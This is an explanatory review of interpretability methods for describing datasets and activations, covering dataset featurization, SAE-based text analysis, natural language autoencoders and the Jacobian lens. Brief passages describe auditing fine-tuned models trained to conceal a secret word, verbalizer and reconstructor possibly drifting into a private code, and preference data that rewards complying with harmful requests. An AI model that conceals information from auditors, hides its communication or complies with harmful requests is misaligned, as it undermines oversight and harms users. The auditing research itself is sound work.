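GPT-4o marks each feature as true or false of a text, and the prompt requires it to choose even in unclear cases. A mildly positive review and an ecstatic one may therefore get the same mark for "is enthusiastic". In their experiment on human preferences, Bravansky and colleagues had responses rated from 1 to 10 on each feature, but only after the pipeline had used true-or-false marks to choose the features. They also note that the method doesn't represent hierarchies. GPT-4o could therefore mark "discusses football" as true of a text and "discusses sport" as false of the same text.

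Showing only the true sentences makes caching possible, but it discards information. If "includes dialogue" is false of a story, the scoring model's prompt doesn't mention dialogue, though saying that the story has none might help. The pipeline can take the absence of a feature into account only if GPT-4o proposes a sentence that states it, such as "lacks narrative or character development", which appeared in one of the final lists.

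Another problem is that negative sentences can be true of nearly every text. One list for preferred chatbot responses includes "lacks detailed descriptions of olive oil benefits" and "lacks detailed comparisons to other building collapses". GPT-4o presumably generated the first while comparing a brief reply about olive oil with other texts, but it is literally true of nearly any response. The 5 per cent rule removes rare features, but no rule removes nearly universal ones. The objective doesn't exclude them either, because a sentence can lower perplexity without distinguishing one text from another. "Lacks detailed descriptions" may help simply by indicating that the reply is short, in which case the sentence was chosen for a reason unrelated to olive oil.

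A predicate that is true of every text doesn't improve Zhong and colleagues' objective. They model the probability of a text as proportional to exp(*w*₁φ₁(*x*) + *w*₂φ₂(*x*) + …), where φ₁(*x*) is 1 if the first predicate is true of the text and 0 otherwise, and *w*₁ is its weight. The probabilities cover only the texts in the dataset and must add up to 1. A predicate that is true of every text multiplies the exponential by the same factor for each one, and this factor cancels out when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.

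The 5 per cent rule guards against sentences that quote a striking phrase from one text, which would make that text much easier to predict but would not describe the rest. It also removes properties that are rare but important. Bravansky and colleagues suspect that this is why their features produced a less varied set of successful attacks on one of the models they tested. The threshold can be lowered, but that leaves more candidates to score.

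The chosen descriptions also depend on the models used. If GPT-4o wrongly judges that a sentence is true of a text, the scoring model receives a false description, which will often raise its perplexity and make the sentence less likely to be chosen. The objective therefore corrects some of GPT-4o's errors, but not the scoring model's own peculiarities. Bravansky and colleagues replaced Llama with Mistral 7B Instruct when describing a collection of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), because Llama sometimes refused to write them. In early tests, they also found that Mistral did worse at modelling texts it had generated itself.

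The rest of the prompt can also affect which sentences are chosen. For the preference data, the scoring model receives the conversation before each response. A sentence gets credit only for information that isn't already clear from that conversation, so naming the topic should help less than describing the tone or format.

The pipeline randomly picks the comparison texts and later picks randomly from each cluster. The greedy search can also settle on a set of descriptions that is good but not the best. Bravansky and colleagues suggest checking the resulting descriptions by repeating the run with different settings or asking experts in the field.

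### Features of texts, not of activations

The pipeline uses only the probabilities Llama outputs when it scores a text, not the activations that produce them. The features are therefore properties of the texts, described by GPT-4o and chosen because they help Llama predict them. This is true even when a language model wrote the texts. The list might then include "uses a direct refusal", which describes what that model wrote but not how it came to write it.

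In *LLM-Driven Feature Discovery*, a language model lists 10 to 20 features for each part of a chat transcript. The method then clusters these features and has a model name each cluster, without testing how well they predict the text. Its developers sometimes thought of it as a "black box SAE" (sparse autoencoder). Unlike a sparse autoencoder's directions, however, these features have "no direct relation" to the model's computation, so researchers can't use them to steer the model by changing its activations.

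The pipeline records which sentences are true of which texts. A researcher could use this record as labels to connect the sentences to a network, by running the same texts through any open model, collecting the activations and training a probe for each sentence. The probes would show whether the property each sentence describes is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

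## What dataset featurization recovers, compared with other ways to describe a dataset

A list of sentences can help Llama predict a set of texts even if none of them matches a distinction a person would draw. Bravansky and colleagues therefore tested dataset featurization on texts that already had class labels. They withheld the labels from the pipeline, then checked whether its sentences had recovered the classes.

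### Recovering known classes

The texts came from DBpedia (a database built from Wikipedia), from New York Times articles published between 1987 and 2007, and from Amazon product reviews. Bravansky and colleagues drew three subsets of 500 texts from each source, with 100 texts in each of five classes. In the Amazon subsets, for example, a class is a type of product, such as books or beauty products. They used three measures:

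- Class coverage is the highest correlation between membership of a class and any one sentence on the list, averaged over the five classes.
- Reconstruction accuracy is the share of texts that a logistic regression assigns to the right class when its only inputs are the true-or-false marks for the sentences. Guessing would give 20 per cent.
- Semantic preservation is the number of classes for which Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic, judges that at least one sentence has the same meaning as the class description.

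A sentence that is true of 90 of the 100 texts in a class and 10 of the other 400 has a correlation of 0.875 with that class. A sentence that is true of every text in the class and every text in a second class has a correlation of only 0.61. Three sentences this broad can still give perfect accuracy, because three true-or-false marks have eight possible combinations and there are only five classes. High accuracy therefore doesn't require any sentence to match a single class. A sentence can also match a class closely without naming it.

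For comparison, Bravansky and colleagues put 100 of the texts into a single prompt and asked GPT-4o for 50 features about their topics. They also tested the pipeline's intermediate stages by drawing sentences at random, either from GPT-4o's raw proposals or from the pool that remains after clustering and the 5 per cent rule. The table's last column shows how many of the 15 classes in a source's three subsets are named by at least one of 50 sentences.

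| Source | Method | Coverage, 10 sentences | Coverage, 50 | Accuracy, 10 sentences | Accuracy, 50 | Classes named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | Prompting | 0.805 | 0.911 | 94.8% | 99.5% | 2 |
| | Raw proposals | 0.711 | 0.807 | 89.6% | 94.8% | 7 |
| | After clustering | 0.674 | 0.897 | 84.9% | 98.7% | 7 |
| | Full method | 0.886 | 0.929 | 98.6% | 99.4% | 10 |
| New York Times | Prompting | 0.362 | 0.546 | 54.7% | 73.1% | 0 |
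| | Raw proposals | 0.375 | 0.499 | 56.1% | 73.6% | 1 |
| | After clustering | 0.433 | 0.703 | 63.3% | 84.7% | 1 |
| | Full method | 0.530 | 0.723 | 73.1% | 86.5% | 2 |
| Amazon | Prompting | 0.422 | 0.585 | 59.0% | 73.6% | 4 |
| | Raw proposals | 0.237 | 0.370 | 44.6% | 56.1% | 2 |
| | After clustering | 0.244 | 0.522 | 44.5% | 68.9% | 2 |
| | Full method | 0.484 | 0.632 | 62.8% | 76.8% | 8 |

The full method has the best score in every column, except that prompting is 0.1 points more accurate on DBpedia with 50 sentences. Choosing sentences by perplexity matters most for short lists. With ten sentences, it is 10 to 18 points more accurate than drawing at random from the same pool, but with 50 it is only 1 to 8 points more accurate. On all three sources, 20 chosen sentences give higher accuracy than 50 random ones (85.1 against 84.7 per cent on the New York Times). This is good evidence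 for selecting by perplexity, because the selection doesn't use the labels.

The other stages contribute less consistently. On DBpedia, a list of ten sentences was less accurate after clustering than before, although Bravansky and colleagues conclude that each of these stages improves the features.

The sentences are much better at separating the classes than at naming them. On the New York Times, 50 sentences identified the right class for 86.5 per cent of texts, but Haiku found a matching description for only two of the 15 classes. Haiku gave a yes-or-no answer on whether two descriptions had the same meaning, so it may have rejected sentences that were close but narrower or broader than the class.

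Bravansky and colleagues counted how many sentences each method needs to reach 95 per cent of its own best score and stay there. For class coverage, the full method needed 14 to 19 sentences and prompting needed 31 to 41. For accuracy, the ranges were 5 to 21 and 11 to 37. For semantic preservation, which measures naming, prompting needed fewer sentences than the full method on every source. It needed 22 against 25 on DBpedia, 1 against 12 on the New York Times and 32 against 35 on Amazon. This is partly because a low best score is easy to reach. Prompting named no New York Times class at all, so its best score there was zero, which it reached with its first sentence.

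Limits on prompt length meant that GPT-4o saw only 100 texts, whereas the pipeline used all 500. But GPT-4o had the advantage of a prompt that asked for topics, and the classes are topics. Without that hint, accuracy with 50 sentences fell from 99.5 to 97.7 per cent on DBpedia and from 73.6 to 58.7 per cent on Amazon, but rose from 73.1 to 78.7 per cent on the New York Times. The results of prompting thus depend on the wording in ways that are hard to predict, though a single prompt costs far less than the pipeline's thousands of calls.

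The labels record only topics, so a sentence that correctly describes tone or structure earns no credit, even though GPT-4o's instructions encourage such sentences. GPT-4o may also have seen these public texts and their categories during training. Bravansky and colleagues considered their subsets diverse enough to prevent it from relying on memorised classes, but they didn't test this, for example with texts written after GPT-4o's training. Familiarity with the texts could raise all the scores, but it is less likely to explain the gap between chosen and random sentences, since GPT-4o wrote both. The tests evaluate descriptions of texts, so even a perfect score wouldn't show what any network represents internally.

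### Predicting which response people prefer

Bravansky and colleagues also tested the features by using them to predict which of two responses people will prefer. They used HH-RLHF, a collection of rated responses from AI assistants, and SHP, which contains replies written by Reddit users. For each collection, the pipeline chose 50 features from 1,000 preferred responses. An OpenAI model then rated responses on each feature, and they fit a linear regression to predict people's preferences from those ratings.

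The baseline was a set of 14 features that experts wrote for an earlier study, such as "is factually correct" and "is easy to understand". The table also shows a win rate. The fitted model picked the best of several responses from a small language model, and the win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred that pick to a random one of the others.

| Features | HH-RLHF accuracy | HH-RLHF win rate | SHP accuracy | SHP win rate |
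|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 from experts | 68.9% | 81% | 65.9% | 56.2% |
| First 5 from the pipeline | 63.6% | 83% | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| First 14 from the pipeline | 65.5% | 82% | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| All 50 from the pipeline | 68.1% | 80% | 67.9% | 55% |

With 50 features, the pipeline comes within a point of the experts' features on HH-RLHF and beats them by two points on SHP. With 14, it is 3.4 points behind on HH-RLHF and level on SHP. The experts' features are therefore at least as informative individually, and the pipeline compensates by using more of them.

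More features didn't make the model better at choosing responses. On SHP, the win rate fell from 68.5 to 55 per cent as the number of features rose from 14 to 50, although accuracy improved. Bravansky and colleagues also trained pairs of preference models on separate parts of the data and checked whether the response one model scored highest also scored well on the other. On SHP, the most consistent pair used five features, probably because models with more features fitted noise in the ratings.

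The pipeline chose the features using only preferred responses. A property that preferred and rejected responses share can lower perplexity as much as one that separates them, so some of the 50 features may be useless for this task. In another application to adversarial prompts, 20 features from the pipeline did about as well as 500 clusters of human-written examples.

### Sentences fitted to a statistical model or to preferences

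Zhong and colleagues look for predicates that make a statistical model fit the data, so they can use the same search for different tasks. They tested it on clustering, trends over time and classification. For clustering, they used 2,048 texts from each of five collections, which had 4 to 21 topic classes. For the other two tasks, they translated New York Times articles into several languages and varied the topic, place and language of the texts. These tests fill one of the gaps in Bravansky and colleagues' experiments, where every class was a topic.

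They matched each known predicate with a learned one and scored each pair in two ways. The F1 score measures how closely the set of texts that one predicate is true of matches the set for the other. For the similarity score, GPT-4 compared the wording of the two predicates and gave 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related meaning and 0 for an unrelated one.

| Method | Clustering: F1 / similarity | Trends over time: F1 / similarity | Classification: F1 / similarity |
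|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 0.27 / 0.45 | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.51 / 0.42 |
| No later replacement of weak predicates | 0.53 / 0.54 | 0.47 / 0.50 | 0.58 / 0.44 |
| Random candidates instead of a learned direction | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.68 / 0.62 |
| Full method | 0.64 / 0.57 | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.73 / 0.70 |

Both the adjustable direction and the repeated replacement of weak predicates help. In clustering, the full method also slightly outperforms GoalEx, an earlier method designed only for that task (average F1 of 0.62). When Zhong and colleagues shuffled the articles in the test of trends, the average F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.47, so the search had used the dates as well as the texts. Dataset featurization cannot do this.

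In clustering, the full method improves F1 much more than it improves the wording, and the DBpedia results help explain why. The learned predicate closest to "athlete" was "sports", which had an F1 of 0.98 but received only half the possible score for meaning. Texts about sports in DBpedia are nearly always about athletes, so both names fit almost the same texts. "Animal" and "plant" both matched "a specific species of plant or animal", with F1 scores of 0.65 and 0.68. The wording of this predicate shows that it mistakenly merged the two classes.

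Zhong and colleagues also applied the classification model to user votes between Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Opus, two language models with similar overall ratings. They found that Llama did better on open-ended questions and worse on technical questions and those containing code. The organisers of the vote had reached the same conclusion by hand. Zhong and colleagues warn that the method is slow, because a language model must check every candidate predicate against every text, and that the predicates are sometimes redundant.

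*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) turns people's preferences between pairs of responses into a "constitution", a short list of written principles. A language model proposes principles that might explain the preferences, and a clustering step, which Bravansky and colleagues later adopted, removes near-duplicates. The method then tests the remaining principles and discards those that do badly.

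*Inverse Constitutional AI* measures success by agreement rather than perplexity. Agreement is the percentage of pairs for which a language model following the constitution makes the same choice as the person. A principle that fits both responses equally well can't raise agreement, because it gives the model no reason to choose either. Using agreement avoids the weakness of choosing features from preferred responses alone, but it requires a label for every pair, while dataset featurization doesn't need labels until the regression.

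### Sparse autoencoders as readers of text

Instead of asking a language model to propose sentences, researchers can run texts through a sparse autoencoder and name only the entries that turn out to matter. HypotheSAEs, a method from 2025, does this for texts with a known outcome, such as headlines and the engagement they received. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) sets out its three steps:

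1. Train an SAE on text embeddings.
2. Select the entries that best predict the outcome.
3. Have a language model describe each selected entry, which gives a hypothesis of the form "headlines that contain this concept receive more engagement".

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) points out that any statistical model can select the entries in the second step. A researcher can therefore look for entries that still predict the outcome after accounting for known factors. In studies of cause and effect, *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) uses SAE entries to represent confounders, which are properties of a text that could distort the estimated effect.

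In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) apply the approach to seven preference datasets. They subtract one response's embedding from the other's and train an SAE on the differences. The SAE has only 32 entries, and an average of four are active for each pair. Unlike in an ordinary SAE, an entry's strength can be negative, so its sign shows which response has more of the property. They then use a regression to estimate how each entry affects a response's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in length constant.

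Movva and colleagues judged the result by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The SAE entries averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a language model fine-tuned to predict the choices. They put this at 67 per cent of the fine-tuned model's improvement over chance. These figures aren't comparable with Bravansky and colleagues' accuracies, because the measure differs and Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers.

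One collection also includes people's written explanations for their choices. A language model judged that 60.4 per cent of these explanations matched at least one of the four active entries, while 33.3 per cent matched at least one of four random inactive entries. The high rate for random entries shows that vague descriptions match easily, but the gap is still large.

The names are less reliable than the predictions. Movva and colleagues had a language model apply each description to 300 new pairs and measured the correlation with the entry's actual strength. On average, 19.6 of the SAE's 32 descriptions passed a test of statistical significance, and the mean correlation was only 0.33. Principal component analysis of the same embeddings produced 4.9 significant descriptions out of 32. Movva and colleagues discard entries that fail the test and treat the remaining descriptions as starting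 points for reading the examples.

Some of Movva and colleagues' findings resemble those of Bravansky and colleagues, although their methods have little in common. On HH-RLHF, "implies a misunderstanding" had one of the most negative weights in Bravansky and colleagues' regression, and Movva and colleagues found that expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowers a response's chance of being preferred by 14 percentage points. On Reddit, one method identified a preference for "a playful and whimsical tone" and the other identified a preference for informal language and slang. Such agreement is better evidence for a description than either method's own scores.

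Movva and colleagues report that their method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI. It also found some that the other method missed, including a strong dislike of refusals in LMArena, a public site where users vote between models. Refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, often because the rival response complied with a harmful request.

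To test whether this property mattered, they trained a preference model on the LMArena votes, then trained it again after reversing the votes in the 1,000 pairs where the property was strongest. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent (random guessing would score 25), and its other scores changed by no more than the margin of error. Because the experiment changed the data directly, it shows that the pairs the entry picked out affect what a model learns.

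### Cost and accuracy against language models

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use an existing large SAE, so they don't need to train one for each collection. They run every text through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record the highest strength each of the SAE's 65,536 entries reaches in the text. Most entries already have labels, so one pass through the reader checks a text for tens of thousands of properties. The same reader can process texts by any author, including other language models.

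To compare two collections, they calculate how often each entry is active in each collection and rank the entries by the difference. They first tested this on collections with known differences, and GPT-5 scored how well the top five entries matched the true difference, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.75 for descriptions of films in different genres and 0.8 for answers written in different tones.

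They then compared the method with a language model that reads pairs of responses, proposes differences and summarises or clusters them. A separate model judged how often each proposed property occurred. On average, the properties proposed by the SAE showed larger differences in frequency. For example, the SAE revealed that Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in questions more often than nine other leading models of the time. The purely language-model methods also used 2 to 8 times as many tokens, not counting those needed to train the SAE. The saving is greatest when there are many collections to compare, because each text goes through the reader only once, while the language model has to read it again for every comparison.

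The SAE was also more reliable than the language model at finding unexpected combinations of properties. Jiang and colleagues added ten artificial texts to 990 ordinary ones, including Croatian texts full of emojis and slang discussions of baseball rules. The SAE recovered the planted combinations. The language model found them in some runs and missed them in others, even though only the order of the texts had changed.

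These results favour SAEs over direct prompting, but dataset featurization also beat direct prompting in most of its own tests. None of Jiang and colleagues' baselines chooses sentences by perplexity, as dataset featurization does, so their results don't show whether SAEs or dataset featurization works better. Their SAE method still relies on a language model to relabel the top 200 entries and summarize them.

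An SAE also misses some properties of a dataset, because it can detect only the features in its dictionary. Jiang and colleagues found that the SAE they used retrieved texts best when the texts resembled the chats it was trained on. About 4,000 of its dictionary entries had no label, possibly because Goodfire, the company that trained it, had removed many features related to harmful content. The dictionary may also have suffered from absorption, in which case some entries would detect less than their labels describe.

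A large dictionary also makes chance findings more likely. If 65,536 entries each had a 5 per cent chance of appearing to differ between two identical collections, about 3,300 would do so. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore argues for combining many hypotheses with statistical tests designed for testing many at once.

Jiang and colleagues also used findings about training data to predict the behaviour of Tulu 3, an open language model. In 10,000 of its training examples, SAE entries for mathematics and lists in the prompt often occurred together with an entry for "hope" in the response, because the responses contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts and found that Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase, especially on problems with several parts and a named character. Some programming questions with these properties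 also triggered it, whereas Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same base model, never used the phrase. The experiment shows which properties of a prompt produce the behaviour, but not how Tulu 3 represents them, because the SAE belonged to the reader model.

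## How natural language autoencoders put an activation into words

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) turn an activation directly into text, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions that still need names and dataset featurization produces names without using activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced NLAs in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, and trained them for three of Anthropic's Claude models and several open models. Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of English instead of a list of feature strengths.

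### From activation to text and back

The activations come from the residual stream, the list of numbers that a language model keeps for each token and that every layer adds to. An NLA reads activations from one fixed layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model. The NLA consists of two modified copies of the model, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, while the original stays unchanged.

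A language model normally first replaces each input token with a list of numbers called an embedding. The verbalizer's prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains one placeholder token. The NLA replaces that token's embedding with the activation, which has the same length. The verbalizer then writes an explanation one token at a time. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina et al., 2026) reports an average of 130 tokens per explanation in the released open models, with a maximum of 150.

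The NLA scales the activation to a fixed size before inserting it. In the open models, this size is much larger than that of a normal embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the large size lets the activation pass almost unchanged through the verbalizer's early layers until it reaches layers whose weights can process it.

The reconstructor is a copy of the model cut off after the layer that the activation came from. Its prompt contains only the explanation, presented as a text to be summarised. A learned linear map, plus a constant, turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token of the prompt into an estimate of the original activation. The verbalizer writes the explanation from one activation, with no text as input. Since the reconstructor doesn't receive that activation, the explanation has to contain whatever distinguishes it from other activations.

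### The loss and the fraction of variance explained

The loss is the average squared distance between an activation *h* and its reconstruction, AR(*z*), where *z* is the explanation:

loss = average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

The average runs over activations from a large collection of texts and over the explanations that the verbalizer might write for each. To make the result easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert it to the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

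FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²), where *h̄* is the mean activation.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and produces only two activations, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), equally often. Both have length 1, the length to which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale all activations. Their mean is (0.6, 0), and each activation's squared distance from it is 0.64. The table shows four possible reconstructions of the first activation, assuming that the NLA reconstructs the second one equally well.

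| Reconstruction of (0.6, 0.8) | Squared error | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0), the mean | 0.64 | 0 |
| (0.96, 0.28) | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| (0.88, 0.47) | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| (0.6, 0.8), exact | 0 | 1 |

If the verbalizer wrote the same text for both activations, the reconstructor could do no better than predict the mean. Raising the FVE therefore requires different explanations for different activations. Because of the rescaling, only an activation's direction counts, so its explanation contains no information about its size.

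### Why the two halves learn differently

For a single activation, the expected loss is a sum over every text *z* the verbalizer could write:

Σ *P*(*z* | *h*) · ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

The reconstructor's weights affect only the second factor, the error, so the gradient with respect to these weights is the average gradient of the error over texts drawn from the verbalizer. This gradient can be estimated by sampling explanations and pairing each with its original activation as the target, which makes training the reconstructor an ordinary regression problem.

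The verbalizer's weights affect only the first factor, the probability of each text. The error of a particular text doesn't depend on them at all, because once the verbalizer has written the text, the text is fixed. Nor can training adjust the text itself in small steps, the same obstacle that Zhong and colleagues met with predicates. The gradient is

Σ ∇*P*(*z* | *h*) · ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

and computing it directly would require every possible text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁶⁵⁰ texts of 130 tokens. But ∇*P* equals *P* · ∇log *P*, which turns the sum back into an average over sampled texts:

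average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖² · ∇log *P*(*z* | *h*)

This is a standard reinforcement learning problem. The verbalizer generates several explanations, and training makes the ones with better results more likely. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the GRPO algorithm, which compares several explanations of the same activation. If four explanations have squared errors of 0.10, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.30, the first two become more likely and the last two less likely. The reward applies to the whole explanation, so a sentence that contributed nothing also becomes more likely if the rest was good.

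The verbalizer and reconstructor are updated separately on the same batch. The reconstructor trains on the sampled texts as fixed inputs, and the verbalizer trains with the reconstructor as a fixed scorer.

According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the method, the actual reward is the negative logarithm of the squared error. Reducing the error from 0.4 to 0.2 therefore raises the reward as much as reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the logarithm to deal with unusually large activations in Google's Gemma-3-27B, but the rescaling has since removed that problem. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training was slower, but the explanations were better written at the same FVE.

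### The warm start

Two plain copies of the model make a poor starting point. The verbalizer has never encountered an activation from a late layer in place of an embedding, and its first outputs are nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training on summaries:

1. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and record the activation at the last token.
2. They give each shortened text to another model, Claude Opus 4.5, and ask for the four or five features that a language model would find most important for predicting what comes next.
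3. They train the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

One of the texts, about a purge at the Korean court in 1519, breaks off mid-name at "Annals of the Jos". Opus 4.5 wrote that the name of the Joseon dynasty had to be completed, that the text read like a formal chronicle, and that an account of the next day's cabinet meeting should follow. Opus 4.5 had no access to the activation, so its summary is an informed guess at what a model might represent at that point.

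This stage typically gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. It also teaches the verbalizer to write short paragraphs with bold headings, a style that persists through the rest of training. During reinforcement learning, a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, discourages the verbalizer from drifting from this style. An odd string of tokens must then improve the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty.

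Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases. They hoped to limit these by using mainly ordinary documents instead of conversations with an assistant, where Opus 4.5 might have speculated about the assistant's motives. The method still needs no human labels, but another model's summaries shape its explanations from the start.

Reinforcement learning then raises the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8, with each doubling of the number of training steps adding roughly the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, the model card of an open verbalizer for layer 20 of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, gives an FVE of 0.752, measured on the kind of text used in training.

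### What the loss leaves open

The loss measures only whether the reconstructor can recover the activation. It doesn't require the text to be readable or true. If a perfect NLA's verbalizer were changed to swap the words "fire" and "snow", and the reconstructor were trained to reverse the swap, every activation would be recovered exactly as before. The loss would be the same, although the explanations would have the two words the wrong way round. The same holds for any one-to-one exchange of texts, including one that replaces every English explanation with gibberish.

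Something like the gibberish case occurred in early experiments without the warm start, when some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added the warm start for this reason. They haven't seen the problem since, but they expect that enough further training would produce a private code.

A verbalizer could also succeed by reproducing the input. The reconstructor started as a copy of the original model, so giving it the original text should put it in a similar state. Explanations sometimes quote the input word for word, but they can't reproduce all of it because they are under 500 tokens long and the training activations come from longer passages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that, with so little space, describing the model's internal processing may help reconstruction more than quoting the input.

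The explanations are therefore readable because of the warm start and the penalty. Their accuracy depends on whether true statements happen to be the easiest way to reconstruct the activation, and many specific claims in the finished explanations are false.

Dataset featurization has a similar bottleneck. It keeps words that help to recover a text's wording, as an NLA keeps words that help to recover an activation. But Bravansky and colleagues score sentences with a fixed model, Llama, so a sentence can lower perplexity only through the meanings Llama has already learned for its words. Swapping "snow" and "fire" would make Llama's predictions worse. GPT-4o's true-or-false marks add a second check. An NLA has no such check and no fixed scorer. Its reconstructor learns alongside the verbalizer, so the two can end up using words with meanings that a reader wouldn't expect.

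In return, an NLA is far more flexible than methods that draw on a fixed list of sentences or a fixed dictionary of directions. It writes a new text for each activation and can mention something that appears in no other explanation.

### Earlier readouts in single words

The simplest way to read an activation in words is the logit lens. A language model's last step multiplies the final layer's activation by a matrix *U*, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next. The logit lens applies this step to an activation *h* from an earlier layer, as though the remaining layers did nothing:

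scores = *U* · norm(*h*)

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling before the last step. The tokens with the highest scores serve as the description. This works best in late layers, because earlier layers may store the same information in a different form.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with a method they call the Jacobian lens. They measure how a small change to each number in the earlier activation would change each number in the final one, at the same token and at all later tokens. They average these effects over a thousand texts to get one matrix *J* for each layer:

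scores = *U* · norm(*J* · *h*)

Suppose the final layer has two numbers, the first for "spider" and the second for "legs", and an earlier layer stores them in the opposite order. An earlier activation of (0, 1) stands for "spider", but the logit lens returns "legs". The later layers swap the two numbers, and *J* is the matrix that performs the swap. It turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), so the Jacobian lens returns "spider".

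*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares the two lenses on the 34-layer model Gemma 3 4B. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", so the model has to identify the animal before it can describe its legs. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and earlier layers produce words such as "been" and "not". With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, before "legs" and "claws" replace it.

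Averaging keeps the effects of an activation that recur across contexts, rather than those peculiar to one text. The lens's top words are therefore those that the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The lens can miss representations that never affect the model's output, and its readouts from roughly the first third of a model are mostly noise.

Each direction in the Jacobian lens belongs to a single token, so researchers don't have to label it as they do SAE directions. But a concept that takes several tokens to express has no direction in the basic version, and a ranked list of tokens doesn't show how the words are related. "Spider" and "legs" might mean that the model is representing a spider's legs or a spider on someone's legs. An NLA can write a sentence that specifies which, though the sentence may be wrong. The Jacobian lens leaves less room for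 invented details, because once *J* is fixed, the lens only multiplies, rescales and ranks.

The two also capture different amounts of an activation. Gurnee and colleagues find that about 25 of the lens's directions are strongly active at a time in the middle layers. According to *J-Space*, these account for at most about 10 per cent of the variance beyond what random directions would. That percentage isn't directly comparable with an NLA's FVE, because the NLA's reconstructor is a large trained network that can supply much of the detail itself.

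Other researchers had trained models to answer questions about activations, using examples with known answers. NLAs differ by training on the round trip from activation to text and back. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design, called Consistency Lens, in 2023. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also credit Chalnev, who independently developed Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles at about the same time. Like an NLA, his method pairs a verbalizer with a reconstructor and begins with supervised training, followed by reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift.

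### Describing the difference between two models

A verbalizer accepts any list of numbers of the right length, even one that no model has produced. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) fed an SAE's directions to a verbalizer and sometimes got reasonable labels, although they call the trial unscientific and don't know why it works. In the reverse test, the reconstructor turned existing labels into vectors, which nearly always scored poorly when compared with the SAE's directions.

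In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) use this freedom to study what fine-tuning changed in a model. They run the same text through the original and fine-tuned models, subtract one model's activation from the other's at the same token, and give the difference to the original model's verbalizer.

This makes sense only if subtracting activations also subtracts their meanings. To test that, Blasi Núñez and colleagues used word analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman". In four open models, 80 to 87 per cent of the explanations mentioned the fourth word of the analogy, and almost none mentioned the subtracted word. The fourth word might appear only because it is associated with the third, as "queen" is with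 "woman". But in analogies where the third word's activation alone never led the verbalizer to mention the fourth, the combined activation still led to a mention of it 77 to 82 per cent of the time.

The verbalizer must also work on a model it wasn't trained on. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this on models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. For Qwen2.5-7B and the two Gemma models, the FVE stayed about the same or rose slightly. For Llama-3.3-70B, it fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts related to the secret. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B was unusable on a version of the model trained further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code.

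Torrielli and colleagues provide a control with models of the same kind, using whole activations instead of differences. They gave identical text to models that concealed different words. The explanations contained the model's own secret word at 12 to 25 per cent of token positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8 per cent. Since the text was the same, the verbalizer must have got the word from the activations.

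Using differences, Blasi Núñez and colleagues recovered the secret word for most of the models, even from unrelated prompts. The best positions were often before the user's message, where the activations are the same whatever the user writes. An auditor could therefore find the word before the fine-tuned model had generated anything. Recovering the word "book" is weak evidence because it appeared in the verbalizer's output for nearly every model.

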